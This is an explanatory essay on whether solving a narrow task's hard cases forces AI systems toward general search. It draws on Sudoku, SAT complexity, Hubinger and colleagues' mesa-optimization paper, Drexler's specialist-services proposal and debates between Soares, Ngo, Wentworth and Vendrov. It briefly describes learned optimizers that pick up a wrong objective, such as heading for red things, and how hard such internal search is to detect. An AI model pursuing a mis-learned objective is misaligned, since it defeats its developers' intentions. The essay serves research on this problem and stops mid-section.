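# Do the hard cases of a narrow task require general reasoning?

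## The claim, the opposing claim and the terms

A narrow AI system is one built for a single kind of work, such as playing Go, translating text or solving contest problems. A general system can do many kinds of work, including kinds it was not trained on. AI safety researchers disagree about how firm the line between the two is. Some hold that a demanding narrow task includes cases that only general reasoning can solve, so developers who push a narrow system hard enough end up with a general one. Others hold that pushing a system hard on one job removes whatever the job does not use. The answer matters for one proposal for safe AI, which is to rely on many capable specialist systems instead of a single system that can do everything.

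### Easy and hard cases of one task

Sudoku is a small example of the problem. The player gets a nine-by-nine grid with some digits filled in and must complete it so that no row, column or three-by-three block repeats a digit. The task is bounded because the input and output have a fixed form, anyone can check whether a solution is right, and the solver has limited time.

One rule is enough to fill in nearly all of an easy Sudoku grid. The solver rules out the digits already in an empty cell's row, column or block, and fills the cell if only one candidate remains. Each new digit is then ruled out for the other cells in its row, column and block, which often leaves one of them with a single candidate, and the process repeats. Computer scientists call this constraint propagation. According to *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (2014), most published puzzles rated easy or mild can be solved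 with elementary steps of this sort.

In a hard grid, the rule stops eliminating candidates while many cells still have two or more, so the solver has to guess. It picks a cell with few candidates, say 4 and 7, writes in the 4 and propagates again. If some other cell then has no candidate left, the 4 was wrong, and the solver erases it and everything that followed from it, then tries the 7. It may have to make further guesses while testing the first one. This procedure is called backtracking. As *Techniques for Solving Sudoku Puzzles* (2012) explains, its advantage is that one contradiction rules out a whole block of possible solutions. *Difficult Sudoku Puzzles Created by Replica Exchange Monte Carlo Method* (2013) uses backtracking to measure difficulty. A puzzle that can be solved with candidate lists alone has depth zero. For the rest, difficulty is the size of the tree of guesses that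 a solver must go through to confirm that the solution is unique.

The rules are the same for every puzzle, but the amount of guessing varies a great deal. *Problem Solving at the Edge of Chaos* (2018) tested two exact solvers on sets of a hundred thousand random puzzles, and for both solvers the average number of backtracks peaked sharply at about 26 clues.

The troublesome part of a task is commonly called its "long tail", meaning the many infrequent cases that together make up a significant share of it. The term conflates three kinds of case. Some are only rare. A Sudoku with 17 clues, the fewest that can fix a unique solution, is unusual, but *Combinatorial Explorations in Su-Doku* (2008) notes that even such a grid may be easy if the first round of propagation goes far enough. Other cases require unusual knowledge. A program translating a report of a cricket match needs the word "googly"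 in its vocabulary, but once it has the word, the sentence takes no more work than any other. The third kind needs much more computation than the typical case. A hard Sudoku is an example, because the solver has a lot of work to do even though the rules and clues completely determine the answer.

More training data helps with rare cases, and a reference book helps with missing knowledge, but neither obviously helps with cases that need long computation. These are the hard instances, and the argument for generality depends on them. They need not be rare. *Problem Solving at the Edge of Chaos* also reports that the clue counts of published Sudokus cluster in the region where backtracking peaks.

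### What training produces

A person wrote the backtracking program and knows how it works. Modern AI systems are trained instead. Developers choose an objective, which is a numerical score for the system's outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) in small steps that improve the score. Because the parameters are selected only by score, nobody chooses how the finished network reaches its answers.

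That method might be a collection of heuristics, learned rules that each give a quick answer without comparing alternatives. Or it might include search, which means generating answers or plans, evaluating them and keeping the better ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the standard vocabulary for this difference, distinguishing what a system has been optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes, if anything. For example, a designer went through many shapes to find a bottle cap that keeps water in, but the cap itself doesn't search. In the paper's terms, the training algorithm is the base optimizer. A trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective is a mesa-optimizer.

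Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. So a high score on hard instances does not by itself prove that the network is searching. They also conceded that it would be difficult to establish whether any given network was an optimizer, because researchers could see little of what went on inside and no precise general definition of an optimizer existed.

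Their two board-game examples are at opposite ends of the range. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a system that searches. For Go, chess and shogi, the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round, the program follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have done well so far but sometimes trying ones it has hardly examined. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new position and estimates who is winning there, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or by running a trained network on the position. It then adds the estimate to the record of every move that led to that position. After many rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often.

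A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Before answering, it may write out intermediate text, called its chain of thought. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, but each new piece becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer chain lets it compute in more successive steps. It can try an approach, write down that the approach fails, and start on another.

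Developers strengthen this habit by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known answer. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a system uses on a single case after training. It can go into a longer chain of thought, a larger search tree, or a hundred separate attempts from which some procedure picks one.

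### Four grades of machinery

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "general", which people use for at least four kinds of mechanism. They are easiest to tell apart in the Sudoku example.

The weakest is more *serial computation*, meaning more steps that must run in order because each needs the result of the last. A program that repeats the propagation rule until nothing changes takes more of these steps on some grids than on others, but it never compares options.

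*Domain search* compares options, but only within the states, moves and goal of one task. A backtracking Sudoku solver is a pure case, since it can solve the hardest nine-by-nine grid but is useless for other tasks.

In *retargetable search*, the goal is an input. Suppose someone adds to Sudoku the condition that both diagonals must also contain every digit. A retargetable solver can accept the new condition and search for a solution without retraining, while a solver with the original conditions fixed in its code cannot. Programmers have long had retargetable tools. *Combinatorial Explorations in Su-Doku* describes the alternation of propagation and search that solves Sudoku as the general procedure for any problem stated as a set of constraints. A solver that reads its constraints from a file can handle timetables as readily as puzzles, but a person must still state the timetable as constraints.

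*Cross-domain reasoning*, which is problem solving that works on kinds of task the system was not trained on, would remove that dependence. A network trained only on Sudoku would have it if it could also make progress on a geometry proof or a fault in an engine. Most people mean this when they say that a narrow system has "become general", and the evidence for it has to be correspondingly strong. For instance, a longer chain of thought on harder problems is evidence only of more serial computation until someone examines what the extra steps do.

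None of the four implies open-ended goals. The backtracking solver has an objective in a thin sense, since it searches for a grid with no contradictions and stops when it finds one. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system may learn the wrong objective. In their example, an agent trained to walk to the doors of mazes, where every door happens to be red, may instead learn to walk to red things. That objective is wrong but no wider in scope than the right one. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. Drexler (2019), from the opposite camp, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that human-like skills do not bring human-like goals with them, and that people expect them to because they model all intelligence on evolved animals. So if we found powerful search in a specialist, we would learn almost nothing about what it pursues.

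### Drexler's case for specialists

K. Eric Drexler wrote that report at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It proposes that advanced AI will take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources, and that a sufficiently complete collection of them could do whatever a single general agent could do. Drexler argues that strongly optimizing a system for a bounded task constrains what else it can do, contrary to the common assumption that more optimization makes a system more capable. For example, the changes that make a race car competitive prevent it from carrying a busload of passengers, and the changes that suit a bus to its job prevent it from holding the land speed record. Similarly, an efficient translation program will not plan a route for a car. Abilities that the task doesn't need take resources to build and run, so an optimizer that accounts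 for those resources will leave them out.

Drexler gives no formula, but the reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let *g* be what a capability adds to the score on the task, *c* the computation it uses and *w* the weight of computation in the objective. The optimizer keeps the capability if *g* > *w* × *c*. If a capability doesn't help with the task, *g* is zero, so the optimizer excludes it if it uses any computation.

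The argument depends heavily on the weight *w*, and Drexler says explicitly that the costs of computing must have "substantial weight". An exact optimizer would discard useless machinery at any positive weight, but training is only approximate, and where computation is cheap relative to performance, the pressure to discard may be too weak to matter. Drexler answers that developers can deliberately set the weight higher than market prices imply, in order to shape the system. He adds that competition also creates pressure to economize, since a commercial system has to deliver results within limits of time, memory and expense. The effect also depends on what the objective penalizes. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that a penalty on running time discourages learned search, because it favours working things out in advance during training, while a penalty on program length encourages search.

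The argument has a second gap, which concerns *g*. Drexler's reasoning excludes abilities that don't help with the task, but people who expect generality to emerge expect it because the hard instances call for it. In that case *g* is well above zero, and an optimizer that penalizes resource use will still select for general ability. The race car example does not settle this, because forty seats would not make the car faster on any part of a race. The two sides disagree about whether the mechanism that solves a task's hard instances with the fewest resources also works on other tasks. If it does, the wider ability requires no extra resources, and the penalty will not remove it.

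Drexler grants part of this about knowledge. Translation is a bounded task in his sense, since both its input and its output are text. Yet translating everything well would require knowledge of sport, history, chemistry and human motives, and he expects developers to build in more and more of it. He cites a Google system that handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters than the version for a single pair, at a quality reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages also produced similar internal patterns, which suggests that the system used one shared representation of meaning for all the pairs. A system can therefore hold very broad knowledge while its task is still translation. His translation example does not show whether the same is true of reasoning.

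Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler reviewed his report section by section in light of large language models. He had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services. Instead, a single technology could translate, summarize, converse, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to particular jobs. He thought this mostly fit his model because general capabilities can support narrow roles, but he conceded that it "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his separate argument that a unified general system would be more complex to build.

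The change also makes evidence harder to interpret. A language model gets its breadth from training on text about many subjects, before developers train it for a particular task. If a model that excels at contest mathematics also reasons well about other things, the hard contest problems may have contributed little to that broader ability.

### Soares's dilemma and Ngo's doubts

The best-known short statement of the opposing claim comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), he discusses several research proposals through short dialogues with imagined versions of their proponents. His "imaginary Eric" recommends splitting AI into separate services, none of which has its own goals about the future. Soares replies that either the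 services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, so they are irrelevant to the alignment problem, or one of them contains enough artificial general intelligence (AGI) to bring the whole problem back. AGI is a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue what its makers intend.

This is more an assertion than an argument, and Soares presents it that way. He describes the post as a window into his thinking, says he is not attempting a full justification, and warns that he has probably misunderstood the people he answers.

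A chess program that beats every human and can do nothing else does not refute the dilemma, because Soares would count it among the irrelevant systems. He claims that a system will be general if it can do the hard part of a job large enough to change the world's situation with respect to AI risk. Puzzles and board games therefore provide only indirect evidence about his claim, by showing what hard instances require in tasks small enough to study. Specialized systems would seriously weaken the dilemma if they did obviously important work, for example in mathematics or engineering, using mechanisms that were useful for nothing else.

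Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, reached a milder verdict after several conversations with Drexler. In *Comments on CAIS* (short for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for his model), he objects that it is harder to ensure the safety of more powerful services, but harder to combine weaker ones into something that can compete with a unified agent. He argues that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly into subtasks. For example, the essay he was writing drew throughout on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote, and he could not see how separate services would share it. He adds that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services turn out to need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those once, in a single system that picks up new tasks quickly. Some service would also have to coordinate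 all the others, and to do that well on unfamiliar work it would need a broad understanding of the world.

Ngo concedes it is plausible that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a unified superhuman system. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data are plentiful without producing general reasoning. A system could then learn to imitate lawyers from court records well enough to take over most of their cases without understanding law as they do.

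Ngo attributes the pressure towards generality to the number of tasks and the drawbacks of keeping them separate, whereas in the argument about hard instances a *single* task is enough. Someone could accept everything in Ngo's comments and still think that a system built only for contest problems will never be able to do anything else.

### The argument as premises

Written out in full, the argument that the hard cases of a narrow task require general reasoning needs seven premises.

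1. Strong performance on the task requires solving its hard instances as well as its typical ones.
2. No stock of heuristics that a feasible system could hold will settle those instances, so the system must do much more computation when it meets one.
3. That computation has to include search, and not just a longer run of fixed steps.
4. The search has to be retargetable, because hard instances break up into subproblems that nobody could list in advance.
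5. Machinery that can handle whatever subproblems the task throws up also works on other kinds of task.
6. Training actually finds such machinery, and pressure on costs does not replace it with something narrower.
7. The system does this work itself and does not hand the hard instances to an external tool, another system or a person.

The premises become less secure down the list, and the conclusion weakens by degrees if one of them fails. The first two imply only that a strong specialist needs more serial computation. The third adds domain search, the fourth adds retargetable search, and the fifth adds cross-domain reasoning. The last two concern whether a trained system will actually contain what the task is supposed to require. Sudoku supports the third premise at most, because a short program with built-in rules and a backtracking loop can solve the hardest grids without ever handling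 a diagonal or a timetable. But Sudoku is a tiny task whose rules fit in a sentence. The argument is more likely to hold for tasks with more varied subproblems, such as those in mathematics and programming.

Drexler can accept the first three premises and keep his position, because he expects optimization to remove only the modelling and search that do not serve the task. He disputes the fifth and sixth. Soares needs all seven to hold, but only for the tasks he considers sufficiently important.

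## Why training on varied cases might favour search

Even if a task calls for search, a network trained on it may not learn to search. Training only raises the score, and it might do that by adding one heuristic after another. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when a network that searches would beat one that only stores rules. In this model, the result depends mainly on how varied the cases are.

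### A budget of bits

The model measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one answer out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. They suggest that training can supply these bits in advance by selecting a network with well-tuned rules, or the finished network can supply them by searching while it works on a case. Rules tuned in advance have to cover every possible case, whereas a search only has to find a good answer to the current one.

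Let *P* be the number of bits that training can supply, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The task has *N* instances, and the model assumes that each needs a completely different policy, meaning a different rule for what to do. Finding a network whose search supplies *x* bits on every instance uses up *f*(*x*) bits of the training budget. The rest goes into tuning, spread evenly over the instances, so each instance receives a total of

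(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The model assumes that training selects the *x* that maximizes this total. Without search, the total is *P*/*N*, so search gives a larger total when *x* is greater than *f*(*x*)/*N*, or equivalently when *N* is greater than *f*(*x*)/*x*.

For example, suppose that *P* is 1,000,000 and that finding a searcher that supplies 40 bits per instance takes 40,000 bits. The threshold is then 40,000/40, or 1,000 instances.

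| Number of instances | Bits per instance without search | Bits per instance with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 96,040 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 49.6 |

With ten instances, training can tune each policy so much that 40 more bits hardly matter, and finding the searcher wastes 40,000 bits. With 100,000 instances, tuning provides only ten bits each, and the searcher provides nearly five times as much. *P* cancels out of the threshold, so in this model a longer training run doesn't favour search any more than a shorter one, as long as both are long enough to cover *f*(*x*).

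Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with biological evolution. Evolution had to spread its tuning over a huge range of situations, so the policies it tuned directly, such as those of plants, had to be very simple. Animals with nervous systems could work out what to do as each situation arose.

They also suggest, based on the model, that if varied tasks create pressure towards search, building many restricted services might avoid it. This suggestion favours Drexler, but it works only if a narrow task has a small *N*, and it isn't obvious how to count *N*.

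### What counts as a different case

Real instances rarely need completely different policies. There are vastly more than 1,000 Sudoku grids, but the rule that fills a cell with its only remaining candidate works on all of them, so *N* is close to one for easy grids. The important number is how many different policies a task needs for the cases that shared rules don't solve, which in Sudoku are the grids on which propagation stalls. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that *N* is vague, because one can divide a task into instances at several levels. Two cases may share broad features but have completely different details.

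The formula also counts bits that nobody needs. Specifying 81 arbitrary digits from one to nine takes fewer than 260 bits, so no Sudoku grid could need 100,000. Suppose that 40 bits are enough to settle any instance in the example above. Tuning alone provides that many for up to 25,000 instances, so between 1,000 and 25,000 instances the formula favours a searcher even though stored rules would be enough. The argument about hard instances needs the higher threshold, 25,000, because it claims that heuristics cannot settle those instances, not just that search would use training more efficiently.

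The assumption about *f*(*x*) is more troublesome. In the model, the amount of optimization needed to find a searcher doesn't depend on *N*. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment, though they expect this to hold only approximately. But Drexler and Soares disagree about almost exactly this point, so the model can't settle their disagreement. Useful search might need a separately learned way of judging progress for each kind of case. If every new kind adds more than 40 bits to the optimization needed to find the 40-bit searcher, that searcher never becomes worthwhile, however large *N* gets.

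Small experiments support the general idea that variety has a threshold. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to continue sequences. Each sequence came from one of *K* random processes that jump between ten states with fixed probabilities. A network could store the probabilities for all *K* processes and work out from the sequence which process was running. It could instead count what followed each earlier occurrence of the current state in the sequence, which works just as well on processes it wasn't trained on.

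With few processes, the networks memorized. Above a threshold value of *K*, they abruptly learned to count. Gibson and colleagues also found evidence of a second, higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, the networks learned to count but went back to memorizing as training continued. Above the second, they seem to keep counting indefinitely.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, saw the same shifts in three other settings, including one where the network had to fit a line to examples. They explain the shifts as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is. Memorizing predicts the training data better but is the more complex strategy when there are many tasks to store. Their account also correctly predicts that the time before a network falls back on memorizing grows more than proportionally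 with the number of tasks.

Neither experiment produced search, though. Counting what followed a state doesn't involve comparing alternatives. Training on varied cases led these networks to compute an answer from each case, and a fixed procedure was enough to do that. This supports the premise that stored answers can't cover varied cases, but it doesn't show that search has to replace them.

### Whether training can get there

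Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower of their thresholds to a race, in which the outcome depends on which mechanism forms faster during training. The bit-counting model doesn't include such a race, because it treats *f*(*x*) as a requirement that training can simply meet.

Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability and discuss it separately. Training methods such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction improves the score, explore only locally. They can reach a searcher only through a series of intermediate networks whose scores rise more or less steadily, and such a series may not exist. A Sudoku network that can write in a guess but cannot yet recognize a contradiction will fill grids with wrong digits. If the parts of a search algorithm are useless until most of them are in place, *f*(*x*) is in effect infinite, no matter how good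 the finished searcher would be. Hubinger and colleagues expect the path to be easier to find with larger networks and with networks that can store intermediate results.

Hard cases may also teach a model nothing if it never solves them. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 64 attempts will all fail more than 99% of the time. The hardest problems in a training set can therefore push the model towards search less than problems it already solves occasionally.

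This doesn't rule out progress on hard problems. If the training set runs gradually from easy to hard, each problem the model learns to solve may help it solve slightly harder ones. Earlier training on text that contains worked solutions could also give it parts of a search procedure to start from. But then the explanation of why search appeared has to include the easier problems and the text, as well as the hard cases.

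The model also assumes that training maximizes performance on the instance where the network does worst, whereas training usually raises average performance. If one case in a thousand needs search, a network that fails all such cases loses only a tenth of a percent of its score. Developers can increase this loss by giving hard cases more weight, as they do when they build a training set out of contest problems.

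### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for learned search that doesn't depend on varied cases. They imagine a system that must output a path through one particular maze. It could store every turn, but the list would be long if the maze were long and complicated, whereas a procedure for solving any maze is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a system that can solve all mazes even though it has only seen one.

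Compression means replacing a separate answer for each case with a shorter procedure that works across many cases. Go, for example, has an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works across all of them. Compression doesn't help a network that learns to classify random noise, because there is no pattern for a shorter procedure to use.

The maze is probably the paper's best illustration of how a narrow system could become general by accident. The system now accepts any maze, but it accepts only mazes, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to make progress on a geometry problem.

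The argument also depends on whether training favours short programs or fast ones. The maze solver is shorter than the list of turns, but it runs more slowly because it has to explore dead ends every time. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on length to favour learned search and a penalty on running time to work against it.

They add a more extreme version, which they label speculative. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, so repeating an operation takes new gates each time. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a given problem is ever a mesa-optimizer.

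This would help Drexler, whose argument relies on penalizing a system for the computation it uses. If the conjecture is roughly right, that penalty removes abilities the task never needed and also pushes the system away from search on the task itself, wherever training can work out rules in advance. But on tasks with many different hard cases, this penalty may conflict with the one on size, because the rules would take up a lot of space. Whether training finds search on such a task depends on which penalty matters more in practice.

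### Wentworth and Vendrov on inner search

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) argues that running time matters more than program length. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Taken to the extreme, this preference leads to something like bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably one of the shortest sorting programs, but it is extremely slow. In deep learning, the developer fixes the size of the network, which determines how much computation and memory it has for each output, and gradient descent looks for the best approximate answer within those limits. If a network has at most 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results, as in Vendrov's example, any computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for running better heuristics. He thinks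 training may well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

Vendrov's claim covers only "search" in the strict sense of comparing candidates, so he doesn't rule out other goal-directed mechanisms, such as the feedback loop in a thermostat. He also allows that training may produce search in domains with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. This exception supports much of the argument about hard instances, since the obvious shortcuts aren't enough to solve a hard Sudoku.

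John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was one of the people Vendrov had criticised, and he replied within days in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). By general-purpose search he means any retargetable process for producing plans. He complains that people take "search" to mean producing complete plans more or less at random and throwing out the bad ones, which he agrees is hopelessly inefficient. In his example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't list possible trips, but notices that their calendar is tight, finds a free slot, and only then picks a store near wherever they will be.

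He argues that training would produce such a process mainly because subproblems are themselves search problems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. It can use the same procedure for each leg if the start and end points are inputs. One procedure that accepts any destination takes less space than a separate one for every leg, so pressure towards compact solutions favours the retargetable version.

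*Searching for Search* (2022), by a researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, applies this to systems with a single fixed goal. Such a system still benefits from being retargetable if its search breaks the problem into parts, because each part has its own target. This is the fourth premise of the argument about hard instances, and it suggests how training on a bounded task could produce retargetable search.

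Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialized, so Wentworth also has to explain how one search procedure can be both general and efficient. He answers that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. If someone is short of time, "find a free slot first" helps them plan a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. In a maze, knowing which passages connect the main areas helps with many start and end points.

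This is a good reason to expect retargetability within one environment, but it seems to count against expecting it across different kinds of task. A heuristic about the passages of a maze is useless for proving a theorem. Wentworth also describes a mechanism that would transfer better to other tasks, a procedure for *generating* heuristics. The solver temporarily ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the original one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which indicates which passages to try first. In principle, the same procedure works on any problem with constraints. Leon Lang, commenting on the post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since the solver needs a good representation of the problem before it can tell what to relax. If that representation comes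 from training on one domain, a network could have the procedure and still be unable to use it in others.

Vendrov called the existence of general heuristic generators a strong argument and wrote that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting learned algorithms of this type, despite the computation they require. He also added the argument to the caveats in his own post. But he accepted the point about subproblems only for recurrent networks, which pass information through the same parameters repeatedly. An ordinary transformer doesn't do that while producing a single token. *Searching for Search* also notes that information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, so the network has to learn a procedure separately for each stage where it needs it, which removes much of the benefit of reusing it.

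He also continued to reject the compression argument. In his view, gradient descent with the usual settings favours networks whose parameters are small in total size, which is different from having a short description. He argued that if trained networks were compact programs, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but in practice they managed about two before performance dropped badly. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two kinds of simplicity may be nearly equivalent, and that even a factor of two would mean a great deal of freedom in the parameters. Neither had a proof, and the exchange ended with Bushnaq describing unpublished mathematics.

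Part of the disagreement was about what counts as search. When Wentworth pointed out that people solve difficult problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, Vendrov called this "not very search-like", because a person may examine only a few dozen possibilities directly. Both views are compatible with a network that takes in new subgoals, works through constraints and rarely compares complete answers. In judging whether specialists become general, such a network's ability to accept new goals matters much more than the number of candidates it examines.

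The objection about recurrence has also weakened somewhat since 2022, because a long chain of thought gives a transformer a form of recurrence. The model can write down a subproblem, work on it and return to the main problem, using the same parameters throughout. Vendrov's argument still applies to the computation inside the network that produces each token, but it gives less reason to doubt that search occurs in the written steps.

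### Predicting text as the extreme case

In one sense, a language model's original training task is very narrow. The input is some text, the output is a set of probabilities for what comes next, and one number measures success. But there is no limit to how difficult the cases can be. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, makes this the basis of an argument against the idea that a model trained on human writing can only become as capable as the people who wrote it. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models, though the argument applies to any model trained this way.)

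Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the first prime from the product would have to factor it, which is far harder when the numbers are large. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper report what they observed, while a model has to predict it. A model also gets perhaps a few hundred serial steps to predict each word of a text that someone may have revised for days. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained to do it ended up thinking as humans do.

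One critic in the comments accepted that such models have no ceiling at human level but rejected the reasoning, because human brains also partly work by predicting sensory input. That task has no upper limit either, since predicting the readings from a particle collider takes a good deal of physics. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a related comparison to the theory that brains learn by constantly predicting the next sensation and build a model of the world in the process. If both tasks are unlimited in the same way, we can't use their difficulty to judge which system is more capable.

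The critic's more important point is that you can't tell much about what a given system will learn from what its objective would reward. Some people try very hard to predict winning lottery numbers, but they still can't. People and language models both have limited resources, and it's often most useful to ignore the hopeless cases. A model that could guess a stranger's next made-up word would score slightly better, but using those resources elsewhere would almost certainly reduce error more.

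Others defended Yudkowsky's post by reading it as claiming only that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, not as describing a perfect predictor. The critic didn't dispute that claim, and it is enough to answer people who think imitation limits a model to human level. But the argument about hard instances also requires training to produce a particular kind of improvement, namely general search.

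A model can also improve at predicting the list of primes without learning a method for factoring, because its score rises whenever it assigns more probability to the right answer. It can learn that large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which raises its chance of guessing the final digit from one in ten to one in four. It can learn roughly how many digits the primes tend to have. Once the first prime is written, finding the second requires only a division.

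Text prediction is also a poor model of a specialist because the breadth of the data could by itself explain any broad abilities. A network trained only on lists of primes would be a cleaner test. It could memorize the small products of primes. The largest would be beyond any search it could carry out, so training on them would do almost nothing to favour learning one. Only the products in between could favour learning a factoring procedure, and only if training could reach that procedure through partial versions that already improved the score.

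## What complexity theory says hard cases require

In Yudkowsky's list of primes, some lines are harder mainly because the numbers are longer. But cases of one task can differ enormously in difficulty even when they are all the same size, so capping the size of a specialist's input won't necessarily keep it away from hard cases. The standard example comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources problems require.

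### Hard and easy formulas of the same size

The example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Each case is a formula whose variables can be true or false, and the solver must either find values that make the whole formula true or establish that none exist. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with three alternatives each, and at least one alternative in every clause must hold. This formula has three variables and four clauses:

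(A or B or C) and (A or B or not C) and (A or not B or C) and (A or not B or not C)

Suppose the solver guesses that A is false, which removes one alternative from every clause. If it then guesses that B is true, the third clause requires C to be true and the fourth requires C to be false. If it guesses that B is false, the first two clauses also require C to be both true and false. So A must be true, and then all four clauses hold whatever B and C are.

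According to Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, the best-known SAT solvers are variants of DPLL, a form of the backtracking method used for hard Sudokus. The number of possible combinations of values grows from eight with three variables to about a quadrillion with 50.

By the early 1990s, several researchers had noticed that SAT solvers dealt with randomly generated formulas surprisingly easily. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed that the difficulty depends on how the formulas are generated. In random 3-SAT, it depends mostly on the ratio of clauses to variables. For formulas with 50 variables, Cook and Mitchell report that DPLL solves most cases very quickly when there are fewer than about three clauses per variable, and does only moderately more work when there are more than six.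 In between, the average difficulty is much higher, with a peak at a ratio of about 4.3, or 215 clauses, where about half of the formulas have a solution.

A formula with few clauses has so many solutions that most guesses work. When there are many clauses, a wrong guess leads to a contradiction almost at once. Near the peak, neither happens. Gomes and Walsh describe these formulas as on a "knife-edge". Each guess leaves a smaller formula that looks much like the original, so the solver must make many more guesses before it can determine whether that formula has a solution.

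The gap widens as formulas grow. Cook and Mitchell cite measurements of a refined DPLL solver by Crawford and Auton. The average computation it needed grew roughly as 2^(*n*/19.5) near the peak and 2^(*n*/68) at higher ratios, where *n* is the number of variables. Going from 100 variables to 300 therefore multiplies the computation by about 1,200 near the peak but by about eight at higher ratios.

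Gent and Walsh (1994) found regions of SAT in which problems are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard, and Gent and Walsh (1996) found the same pattern in several classes of formula. This long tail is relevant here because the rare cases need far more computation but no extra knowledge. Cook and Mitchell add that improved versions of backtracking seem able to handle many of these cases, so some of the difficulty came from the solver rather than the formula.

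The choice of test cases can easily mislead. In 1979, Goldberg proved that DPLL was fast on average for a different kind of random formula, one with clauses of varying length. Franco and Paull later showed that this was weak evidence of DPLL's ability, because those formulas had so many solutions that a fixed number of random guesses would almost always find one. A specialist with an excellent score on "SAT problems" might therefore not have learned to search at all.

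There is partial proof that cleverer rules won't help with the hard formulas. When DPLL concludes that a formula has no solution, its record of failed guesses amounts to a proof in a logical system called resolution. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that as random 3-SAT formulas grow at a fixed ratio of clauses to variables, the chance that a short proof of this kind exists shrinks to zero. No heuristic for choosing the next guess can get around this, however well trained. But the result covers only solvers that reason by resolution, and only formulas without solutions. Where solutions exist, a program called WalkSAT does much better by starting from random values and repeatedly repairing a clause that fails. Cook and Mitchell report that it solved about half of a set of formulas with 2,000 variables near the peak, probably most of those that had solutions, in about an hour each. DPLL was too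 slow to be practical on many formulas with much more than 400 variables.

WalkSAT still searches, since it tries values and checks how they affect the clauses. SAT therefore supports the premise that hard instances need much more computation than typical ones, and makes it plausible that some hard instances need search. A neural network that answers immediately can't use more computation on harder instances.

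### Why a network that answers at once runs out of steps

A transformer consists of a stack of layers. Each layer processes every position of the input at the same time and passes its results to the next, so the number of successive steps equals the number of layers, which developers fix when they design the network. A transformer with 96 layers takes 96 successive steps to read a formula and produce the first piece of its answer, whether the formula is trivial or among the hardest. Wider layers let the network do more at each step but don't add steps.

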